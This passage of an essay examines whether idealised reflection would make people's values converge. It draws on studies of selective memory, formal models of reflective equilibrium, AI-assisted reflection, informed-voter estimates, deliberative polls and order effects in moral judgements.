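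Singer and his colleagues argue that people with limited memories are rational to forget in this way. This is plausible to a degree, because someone with a well-supported view has reason to suspect that a stray objection is mistaken. But the group is trying to find out whether the objection is mistaken, and a member who has forgotten it can't reconsider it later. The simulation also shows only what follows from these rules, and real people may forget differently. In a later lecture, *Rational Polarization and the Importance of Forgetting in Groups*, Singer argued that how and what people forget profoundly affects how well their groups can do.

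Eguia and Hu (2022), in *Voter polarization and extremism*, reach a similar result without a rule that favours one's own side. Their voters find it costly to process detailed information, so they choose how much memory to devote to politics. They all start out preferring a moderate policy and see the same signals, which would eventually convince a perfectly rational person that this policy is best for everyone. Most nevertheless become extreme, and the electorate splits.

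These results matter for proposals like CEV, whose proponents hope that people would think better if they had grown up farther together. Sharing arguments may not make people's views converge if each person remembers different ones.

### Do people remember congenial arguments better?

*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether memory explains why people think better of arguments they agree with. The hypothesis is that such arguments bring related knowledge to mind, which makes them seem stronger. If so, people should be more likely to say they have read a statement when they agree with it, whether or not they have read it.

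The 112 American participants first rated eight political statements, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", from extremely false to extremely true. They then read a 75-word argument for each statement and rated its quality on a six-point scale. Half of the arguments were good, and the other half included evidence against their conclusions. Finally, participants took a surprise test in which they saw ten statements for each argument and said how confident they were of having read each one.

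Participants' opinions strongly affected how they rated the arguments. They rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, but rated the arguments they most agreed with about 1.2 points higher than those they most disagreed with. In the memory test, participants could tell old statements from new ones, but Deans-Browne and colleagues found no overall tendency for them to recognise statements more confidently when these matched their opinions. The researchers found a small effect only for the inconsistent arguments, about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Participants were also worse at telling old statements from new ones for these arguments, so they may have relied on their opinions when they were unsure.

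This is good evidence that people's biased ratings are not explained by a general tendency to remember congenial arguments better. It is weaker evidence that no such tendency develops later, because people were tested in the same session in which they read the arguments. In Zimmermann's experiment, people could recall everything at first, and the bias appeared only after a month. Recognising a statement on a screen is also easier than recalling it unprompted, and Deans-Browne and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wiley in which people did recall congenial arguments better. People may also have more reason to forget a humiliating test result than an argument about gun control.

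People with the same evidence can also keep disagreeing because they discount some of it. The participants remembered the arguments they disliked about as well as the others, but thought less of them. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that discounting an experience can lead to the same long-run beliefs as forgetting it. If Nora remembered every day at sea but gave each bad day half the weight of a good one when she updated her beliefs, she would still arrive at two-thirds. Fudenberg and colleagues think it would be hard to tell the two biases apart from people's beliefs alone.

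### Would perfect recall be enough?

Perfect recall would correct Nora's belief about the sea if her only problem were forgetting the bad days, but not if she remembered them and discounted them. It also cannot correct someone who wrongly expects to hate the convent and never enters it, because she has no experience of convent life to remember. This is one reason Sobel's amnesia model has the evaluator live every life before she judges.

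Giving some days more weight than others is not always a mistake. Nora might think that one glorious day makes up for ten dull ones, and nothing in the theory of memory shows she is wrong. But she can hold that view and still know how many glorious days there were. A biased memory distorts that count, so she may misjudge the life at sea even by her own standards.

A written record could correct the count without requiring a superhuman memory. In research by Walters and Fernbach that Fudenberg and colleagues cite, investors were 10% less likely to recall an investment that lost money than one that made money. They became less overconfident when they relied less on memory.

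The record must be complete, though. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a person who either forgets an experience straight away and for good, or never forgets it. If her behaviour settles, it still settles on a selective-memory equilibrium. A diary in which Nora wrote up 90% of her good days and 45% of her bad ones would therefore mislead her just as her memory does. Mira in QACI faces the same danger, because she can pass on only what she writes down. If each Mira tends to leave out the objections she finds tiresome, a long series of Miras could lose them altogether.

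Someone who can't keep a complete record might form more accurate beliefs by forgetting more, if that made their forgetting even. If Nora recalled only 45% of her good days, the same as her bad ones, she would have a third fewer memories but her belief would be correct. Random forgetting also kept Singer's groups from polarising. But it works well only for a person who still remembers a lot. If Nora recalls just six days at random, her opinion will often be wrong when she has to decide, even though it would be right on average.

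Nora can correct for the bias if she knows what fraction of good days and what fraction of bad days she remembers. She can divide the 900 good days she recalls by 0.9 and the 450 bad days by 0.45, and get 1,000 of each. If she knows that she forgets things but thinks she forgets good and bad days equally, she will still conclude that two-thirds of her days were good. An evaluator like Railton's, who has full information about her own psychology, could make the correction. A real person could estimate her rates by keeping a complete diary for a few months and later testing herself on it.

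Partly correcting for selective memory can be worse than not correcting for it. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a worker can do a quick job, do a careful and more expensive one, or do nothing. She succeeds at only 20% of quick jobs, so she should do nothing. But she remembers all her successes and only 3% of her failures. If she doesn't know about this bias, she may overestimate her ability and keep doing quick jobs, losing an average of 0.6 on each. If she realises that she forgets failures but thinks she remembers 12% of them, she scales up her remembered failures by too little, estimates her success rate at 50%, and chooses the careful job, which loses 0.8.

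She could avoid this mistake by counting her jobs. Since she remembers every success, any job she has forgotten must have been a failure. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that people do know how many experiences they have had. A worker who used that number would work out the true 20% even if she misunderstood how her memory works.

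## Does reflective equilibrium lead everyone to the same place?

The worker could correct her estimate by checking her memories against a fixed number, her total of jobs. Someone who wonders whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five has no such number. Many philosophers think such a person should instead check her moral judgements against each other and against general principles, and revise whatever fits badly. When her judgements and principles support one another, she is in reflective equilibrium.

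Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, as Beisbart and Brun explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). Rawls named it and used it in ethics to support his theory of justice. It suits preference extrapolation because the person supplies her own values, and whoever idealises her only has to help her make them fit together. But two people who start with different values may each make their own values fit together and still disagree. Peter Singer raised this worry about Rawls in 1974, and philosophers have argued about it since.

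### Two ways to resolve one conflict

The method starts from considered judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the views a person actually holds. They can concern a single case or a broad standard. Rawls left out judgements made while upset or frightened, or by people who stand to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that explain her judgements. Where the two conflict, she changes one or the other, and she continues until nothing needs changing.

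*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) uses as an example three judgements from an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. Suppose Ruth and Karl both begin with these judgements.

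They then consider the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It explains their judgements about the judge and the bridge, but it also implies that diverting the trolley is wrong. Ruth accepts the principle and changes her mind about the trolley, while Karl rejects it and keeps all three judgements.

Both positions are consistent and defensible. Ruth can say that Karl has only a list of verdicts with nothing to explain them. Karl can reply that Ruth has given up something she was sure of for the sake of tidiness.

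### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Ruth and Karl have each reached a narrow equilibrium, in which a person fits principles to their own judgements. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels argued for a wide equilibrium, which also includes background theories and the arguments for and against rival principles. A background theory might be about what a person is or how societies hold together. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) thinks it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version to answer the complaint that the narrow one was too conservative.

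In narrow reflective equilibrium, the evaluator needs to know only her own judgements and whatever principles occur to her. In wide reflective equilibrium, someone also has to decide which theories and arguments she hears, when she hears them, and how well their advocates present them.

The order in which people learn things can determine whether they agree. Suppose someone tells Ruth and Karl about a principle that neither had thought of: you may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, but you may not create a new threat to someone. It implies all three of their original judgements. If they hear it at the start, both can adopt it without giving anything up. If Ruth hears it only after she has decided that diverting the trolley is wrong, it conflicts with what she now believes.

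### A score for how well views fit together

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. The model has a fixed pool of sentences on a topic, including their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from it. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another indirectly.

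The model scores her position on three things. Account is how well her theory matches her commitments. Systematicity is how much the theory implies with how few principles. Faithfulness is how much she has kept of what she believed at the start. The overall score is a weighted sum,

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

where the three weights add up to 1. Each measure is 1 minus the square of a shortfall:

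$$A = 1 - \left(\frac{d_A}{N}\right)^2, \qquad S = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{q}\right)^2, \qquad F = 1 - \left(\frac{d_F}{N}\right)^2$$

$N$ is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. For account, $d_A$ rises by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication that she has not yet accepted. For systematicity, $p$ is the number of principles and $q$ is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. For faithfulness, $d_F$ is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, and adding new commitments does not increase it.

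In a run, the agent alternates between two steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. She then keeps the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. If several options tie for best, she keeps her present one if it is among them, and otherwise chooses among them at random. She stops when neither step changes anything, a state that Beisbart and colleagues call a fixed point.

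The trolley example has four sentences: the three judgements and the principle against killing. Ruth uses the weights from Freivogel's main simulations, which are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In her first step, she chooses the principle. It contradicts one judgement and she hasn't yet accepted it, so $d_A$ is 1.3 and account is 0.894. If she used her three judgements as principles instead, account would be 0.994 but systematicity only 0.75, and her overall score would be 0.909 rather than 0.942. In her second step, she accepts the principle and reverses her judgement about diverting the trolley, which raises her score to 0.994. No further change would raise it, so she stops.

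Now suppose Karl cares more about keeping his initial judgements and less about having a simple theory. His weights are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, another combination that Freivogel tested.

| Where they could end | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with Ruth's weights | Score with Karl's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, and diverting the trolley is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
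| All three judgements kept, each as its own principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 |

Karl keeps his three judgements. He and Ruth began with the same commitments, knew the same arguments and made no mistakes, but they reached different positions because each chose the best one by their own weights.

In the model, Ruth's final beliefs also depend on when she learns the principle about redirecting threats. If she and Karl start with that principle in the pool, both adopt it in the first step and finish with a perfect score of 1. If they learn it only after they have settled, Karl still adopts it, since it explains everything he believes. Ruth does not, because her commitments now include the principle against killing and the view that diverting is wrong, and the new principle contradicts both. She could reach a score of 1 by changing her theory and her commitments together, but she changes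 one at a time, and switching theory alone would lower her score, so she stays at 0.996.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run of this model settles at a fixed point. Each step either raises the score or changes nothing, and a finite pool allows only finitely many positions, so the person can't keep improving forever or cycle between positions.

A fixed point may still fall short of the best available position, as Ruth's did when she heard about redirecting threats too late. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a "full" reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else. They ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments in a pool of seven sentences, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In 95% of them the fixed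 point had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs with random weights, the figures were 88% and 65%.

Even one person can have two full equilibria. In one of their examples, someone starts with five judgements, numbered 3 to 7. Principle 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 but rules out 6. Principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 but rules out 4. The principles contradict each other, and nothing in the starting position favours either. In the run they describe, the person first adopts principle 2 and judgement 3, then drops 3 because keeping it makes the theory less simple, and ends up accepting 6 and rejecting 4. With a different random choice at the start, she would have ended up accepting 4 and rejecting 6.

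Freivogel used simulations to test how often the route affects the result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions, making 26,000 runs. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one, whichever way the random choices between equally good options went. Those choices are the only source of path-dependence in the model, so the 77% is a rough measure of route-independence. It is generous because the simulated person considers every sentence and argument together from the start.

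Agreement was less common. In 2,444 pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two equilibria were the same. Those 648 pairs are only 5% of all 13,000, though in some of the pairs Freivogel set aside, both starting positions may have led to the same position without it being a full equilibrium.

Two people can also differ without contradicting each other, if one has a view where the other has none. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could hold both at once without contradiction. Of the starting pairs, 7% were compatible, compared with 31% of the pairs of full equilibria. Many random starting positions contradict themselves, which makes them incompatible with every other position. Part of the increase therefore comes from reflection removing these internal contradictions, not from people coming closer together. But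 the positions also became more alike sentence by sentence, with their average similarity rising from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The results depend a good deal on the weights.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One person has a single endpoint | Two people share an endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% |
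| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% |

People agree most often when they care most about having a simple theory that implies a lot, and least often when they care most about keeping what they started with. Freivogel thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have underestimated how much the search for such a theory promotes agreement. This makes sense because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who insist on one have fewer options. But both people in each of his pairs give these aims the same weight and know the same arguments. Ruth and Karl show that people who weigh the aims differently can reach different conclusions even from the same starting point.

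Freivogel also checked whether reflective equilibrium can justify any position at all. For 30 sets of arguments, he started a run from each of the 2,186 possible positions. Typically, about 870 of these runs reached a full equilibrium, and together they reached only about 22 different ones. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views but no single view, since in all 30 cases every sentence belonged to at least one of the equilibria, and so did its negation.

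These pools are tiny compared with those in a realistic application, which could easily involve more than a hundred sentences. Freivogel expects larger pools to create more ties and more endpoints. He concludes that supporters of the method should give up on a unique answer and accept that several positions can be justified.

### When cases arrive one at a time

Real people seldom have all the relevant cases in front of them. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which each person starts with a rule and then considers cases one at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a thief's attempt failed.

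Suppose someone believes that we should maximise average well-being, and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. She finds the conclusion that we should practise eugenics plainly wrong. Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe four options: she can ignore her intuition, put the case aside for later, change the principle, or tolerate a looser fit between principle and cases. The method doesn't determine which she should choose, so two people who have agreed about everything so far can choose differently and both be applying it correctly.

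In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, everyone reached an equilibrium by reflecting alone, but different people tended to reach different ones. They were more likely to agree if they shared intuitions, began with the same rule, revised it in the same way or handled conflicts in the same way. Even with much of this in common, they could still diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made it easy for each person to reach equilibrium, so they think real people would find it harder to agree. They suspect that if real communities do agree, it is because their members talk to each other, which nobody in the simulations could do.

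This result is less encouraging than Freivogel's, but the models describe different situations. Freivogel's people survey every possible theory before choosing, which is closer to full information, while the people in this model learn as they go, as Fred or Nora would have to. An evaluator who can see all the cases at once avoids some of the choices that lead people to different principles, which is one practical argument for telling her as much as possible before she starts forming her own.

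Discussion may not always lead people to agree either. T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman recommend that people who discover they disagree treat this as a reason to re-examine their views. If they do, their equilibria may be temporary. But in Daniel Singer's simulation, the forgetful groups split even though their members shared every reason with one another.

### Coherent and cruel

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a moral view. They granted for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but denied that people with different starting points would reach the same one. They also imagined people whose views in equilibrium were evil.

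Such a case is easy to construct in the formal model. Suppose a man believes that only members of his clan matter, and accepts everything that follows, including that he may rob and enslave outsiders. One principle implies all his commitments, so he scores 1 for account and 1 for systematicity. He hasn't changed anything, so he also scores 1 for faithfulness. His total is 1, the highest possible, so he stops without revising any belief.

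Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium was too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. That is a fair answer for someone like Karl, who would give up one of his judgements if he cared a little less about keeping it. But it doesn't help with the clansman, who would stay where he is even if the weight were zero, because his theory and commitments already fit each other perfectly.

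Rawls's restrictions on the starting judgements are more useful here. The clansman stands to gain from robbing outsiders, so he should set aside his judgement that robbing them is permissible. The restrictions also limit what a person can consistently recommend. If she thinks people ought to use the method, and that nobody can use it well while terrified, she can't consistently favour a society in which everyone is terrified. But she could favour one that keeps its own members calm and terrifies everybody else. And a man who refuses to trade with outsiders because he thinks them worthless, even though he loses money by it, has no self-interested judgement to set aside.

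Wide equilibrium could correct some cruel views. If the clansman despises outsiders because he thinks they feel no pain, evidence that they do will undermine his principle. But if he already knows they feel pain and thinks it doesn't matter, that evidence won't change his principle. An argument that could change it would have to appeal to something else he believes, such as that his own pain would matter even if he had been born into another clan, and the method can't supply that belief if he lacks it.

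One can also accept the objection and claim less for the method. Reaching equilibrium then shows that someone has thought carefully, but careful thinkers can still be wrong. Freivogel's pluralism allows several views to be justified at once, which is a reasonable claim about what people are entitled to believe. It is more troubling for a theory that makes an idealised evaluator's judgements the standard of what is right, because the clansman's views would then count as right. If a theory treats those judgements only as evidence, his equilibrium shows that his views are consistent, which is weak evidence that they are right.

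### Reflection with superintelligent advisers

Advanced AI could let people reflect far more than anyone has so far. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting, each for millions of years, with different starting points and ways of reflecting. They ask whether most people with power would then come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to bring such a future about. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a dictator probably would.

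The best case for expecting broad agreement begins with the fact that much present disagreement rests on factual mistakes and bad reasoning. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI systems could settle many such questions and point out errors that people would acknowledge once they saw them. We may have failed to answer the remaining philosophical questions because human brains are poorly suited to philosophy. Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Freivogel's simulations add some support, since a shared demand for simple, far-reaching theories reduced hundreds of starting positions to a couple of dozen.

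MacAskill and Moorhouse give these arguments some weight but are not convinced. They also don't think present agreement is a good guide. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for nearly any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support building hospitals. With enough technology, they could run out of improvements they both support. The first might want to turn people's lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would leave people with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

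People also have reasons to conform that may not last. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress is also hard to interpret, because we judge it by modern values and so it naturally seems to have led in the right direction. Much of it also happened because mistreated groups organised and argued for themselves, which chickens can't do and which people might design digital minds never to do.

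The best argument for several stable endpoints is that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so how close their views are now tells us little about how close they would be after much more of it. If people choose different AI advisers, and some of them alter their own minds, even those who start out very similar could end up far apart without making any factual or logical mistake. This would support Yudkowsky's suspicion that different definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent attractors.

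The comparison with walking assumes that reflection wanders at random. If it does, the distance between two people grows on average with the square root of the number of steps, so ten thousand times as much reflection would leave them a hundred times as far apart. If something pulls them both towards the same place, more walking brings them closer. In Freivogel's model, people are pulled towards positions with high scores, and pairs ended up slightly more alike than they began. But different people are pulled towards different places, and the pull is strongest when they share a taste for simple theories. Nobody has shown whether moral reflection over millions of years would pull people towards the same place.

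More reflection also won't help if people ignore its results. Forethought's essay contrasts two people who both fight poverty. One wants to do whatever is best, and would switch causes if she learned of a better one. The other wants to fight poverty in particular, and would carry on even if something else were better. An AI could tell the second person what she would conclude after a million years of thought, and she might not want to act on it.

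MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement, with people trading and compromising where they still disagree. This requires less convergence than a single shared equilibrium would. If two people's equilibria are compatible, as in 31% of Freivogel's pairs, the two people could act on both sets of views without contradiction. Ruth and Karl could not, because she thinks diverting the trolley is wrong and he thinks it is permissible. They would have to bargain over what to do at the switch.

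## What happens when real people are given more information?

Researchers have studied the effects of changing what people know and how they learn it, though on a much smaller scale than Ruth and Karl's million years of reflection. They have estimated how voters would choose if they knew more about politics, brought members of the public together for a weekend with experts, and shown people the same moral cases in different orders. None of these people was close to fully informed, but any account of an idealised evaluator makes assumptions about how people change when they learn or reflect, and these studies test some of those assumptions.

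### Estimating how informed voters would choose

Most voters know little about politics, but some political scientists think this does less harm than one might expect. Voters might use cues, such as endorsements, to choose much as they would with full information, or their individual mistakes might cancel out across millions of votes. Bartels (1996) tested both ideas in *Uninformed votes*.

A cue can be trivial. In 1976 President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing its corn husk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin suggested that this gave Mexican American voters good reason to be suspicious of him. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, replies that neither he nor Popkin has any idea whether Ford was less sensitive to those voters' concerns than his rival, Ronald Reagan. To find out whether cues work, we would need to know how people would have voted if they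 had known more.

Bartels's method estimates this by comparing people of similar background who know different amounts. For example, suppose 1,000 villagers answer a survey about the farming policy and take a short quiz on how it works.

| Group | Well informed | Support among them | Poorly informed | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 100 | 70% | 500 | 40% |
| Landowners | 300 | 30% | 100 | 40% |

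40% of the villagers support the policy. Asking only the well-informed villagers would also give 40%, but most well-informed villagers are landowners, while most villagers are tenants. The method instead assumes that, if informed, tenants would support the policy at the same rate as the well-informed tenants (70%), and landowners at the same rate as the well-informed landowners (30%). Estimated support is then 420 of the 600 tenants and 120 of the 400 landowners, or 54% of all villagers.

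Real surveys cover many characteristics at once, such as age, income and religion, so researchers use a statistical model. A typical one is

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \Phi\big(k\,(x \cdot \beta_I) + (1-k)\,(x \cdot \beta_U)\big)$$

where $x$ lists a person's characteristics, $k$ is their political knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. The weights $\beta_I$ describe how each characteristic affects the choices of informed people, and $\beta_U$ does the same for uninformed people. After estimating both sets of weights from the survey, the researcher sets $k$ to 1 for everyone and reads off how each person would probably have chosen.

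Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for an informed version of that voter. He also reports that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between informed choices and coin flips. Both findings would hold, for example, for a voter who had a 60% chance of backing a candidate but would have had a 70% chance if informed. The mistakes did not fully cancel out across voters, and presidents running for re-election did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate.

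Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, simulated how people would have answered policy questions from 1988 and 1992 surveys if they had been better informed. He found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others.

### Why the well informed may be different

The 54% estimate assumes that the poorly informed tenants would think like the well-informed ones if they knew as much. But nobody assigned knowledge to the villagers at random. Suppose the well-informed tenants learned about the policy at meetings of a tenants' union, which tenants join because they already like the policy. The gap between 70% and 40% would then reflect who joins the union, and telling the other tenants the facts might change nothing. If it changed nothing, and the estimate for landowners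 was right, support would be 39% if all the villagers were informed.

Researchers can reduce this problem by adding union membership to the list of characteristics, but they can't adjust for traits they never measured, such as curiosity or trust in the government. The estimates are therefore good evidence that informed and uninformed people of similar background choose differently, but weaker evidence that information would change the minds of the uninformed.

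"Fully informed" also means less here than it does in philosophy. It describes someone at the top of the survey's scale, who may know who controls Congress and where the parties stand, but who knows only what people at the time have discovered. This is closer to Brandt's standard than to Railton's. If the best-informed respondents all read the same misleading newspaper, the method will count the newspaper's mistakes as knowledge.

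Despite these limits, political scientists have used the estimates for much the same purpose as philosophers use an idealised evaluator. Althaus (2010), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, takes up the old question of how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx and Burke thought interests were objective and did not depend on what people said they wanted. Another answer is to define interests as fully informed preferences, which keeps people's own wants as the standard but corrects for ignorance.

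These estimates give no general reason to expect people to agree once they know more. In the village example, 40% of tenants and 40% of landowners supported the policy when they knew little about it. With more knowledge, the estimated gap between the groups is 40 points. We should expect this if the policy moves money from landowners to tenants, because the groups' interests conflict and they had known too little to see it.

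### A weekend with experts and strangers

Deliberative polling is a more direct way to find out what people would think if they were informed. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about an issue and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning panels of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another. Moderators try to make sure everyone speaks and nobody steers the group towards a consensus. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again.

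*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine of these polls. They covered 13 issues in total, and people ranked three or more options on each issue. Six polls were about electricity in Texas. The others were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and shared property taxes around New Haven in Connecticut.

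People learned a lot and often changed their minds. Where the researchers could measure knowledge, the average participant's score on factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points from beginning to end. On eight of the 13 issues, the option that could beat every other in a majority vote changed over the weekend.

But participants usually did not move towards the same answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by adding up the squares of the shares of people who put each option first,

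$$A = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_k^2$$

which is the chance that two people picked at random have the same favourite. If everyone prefers one option, $A$ is 1, and if four options are equally popular, it is 0.25. Agreement rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell by 0.046.

This measure considers only first choices, and polls on other subjects may turn out differently. In 2019 the organisers of a poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. This does not show that more discussion would have led them to agree, because groups can move closer and still prefer different policies.

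### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List and colleagues were mainly interested in a different kind of convergence. Suppose three equally large groups rank coal, gas and wind power as follows.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| Shopkeepers | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| Campers | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

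Before the discussion, one majority prefers coal to gas, another prefers gas to wind, and a third prefers wind to coal. The group therefore has no stable choice. If it votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

During the discussion, the campers learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between on both. They still want wind most, but now prefer gas to coal. One majority then prefers gas to coal and another prefers gas to wind, so gas wins whatever the order of the votes. The three groups now see their disagreement as one about how much to pay for cleaner power, but they agree no more than before, because each still has a different favourite.

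Preferences of this kind are called single-peaked. The options can be put in one line, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Real populations rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings all fit a single line. The share rose by about ten percentage points on average across the 13 issues. It rose by 14 points for little-discussed issues such as electricity policy and tax sharing, but did not rise overall for the three most familiar ones, the Australian and British heads of state and the New Haven airport.

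When disagreement about an issue increased, the number of rankings that fit a single line also tended to increase, though the link was weak and based on only 13 issues. The researchers write that people "come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

The share rose by about 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end of the weekend, and by only five among the rest. This suggests that people worked out the trade-offs for themselves. If they had copied the rankings of politicians they liked, learning should have made little difference. But, as with the survey estimates, the people who learned most may have been different to begin with.

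In New Haven, the researchers had half of the participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss tax sharing first, so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet. The results suggest that most of the change came from the discussions at the event. But the participants heard from experts, argued with strangers and thought for longer all in one weekend, so researchers would have to test these separately to learn which of them an idealised evaluator needs.

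These results are useful for proposals in which many evaluators have to decide together. A parliament of Noras could face the same problem as the miners, shopkeepers and campers, with the order of the votes deciding whether she goes to the convent, the sea or the farm. Shared information might remove the problem even if her various selves never agreed, as long as it helped them see their options in a common way. Any compromise would still depend on the list of options. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes a deliberative poll on reforms to American democracy, such as ranked-choice voting. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals. Participants could change their minds about each proposal, but the poll would not reveal what they thought of one missing from the list.

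### The same moral cases in a different order

The polls don't show whether one person would reach the same conclusion by different routes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested a small part of this question in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They found that the order in which people considered moral cases affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as other people's. Philosophers had often defended relying on their intuitive judgements by saying that training made those judgements better than a layperson's.

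Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The cases resembled the ones Ruth and Karl considered, with a boxcar in place of the trolley. Everyone rated Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar, and either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker in front of it, or Drop, in which someone opens a trapdoor under a person.

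| Case | Average rating when people saw it first | Average rating when people saw it second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On this scale, 4 means neither good nor bad, so on average people who saw Switch first thought diverting the boxcar was slightly good, and people who had already considered pushing or dropping someone thought it was slightly bad. The order affected views of Push much less.

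The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% rated both cases the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Because the order was random, this suggests that at least one person in five would have answered differently had they seen the cases in the other order.

Philosophers did no better than the other participants. Those who said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on these very problems were affected as much as the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. That shift is larger than among the other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, and the difference could be due to chance.

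The researchers also made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first case. They were more likely to see a moral difference between the two cases, so the instruction did affect their answers, but it did not reduce the effect of order.

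According to a guest post by researchers in the field, Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed these findings.

### The same numbers in different words

The experiment also tested different ways of presenting the same fact. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless someone acted. One programme to fight it would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so both would save 200 people on average. Other participants read about the same programmes described by how many people would die, so the certain option was presented as 600 deaths.

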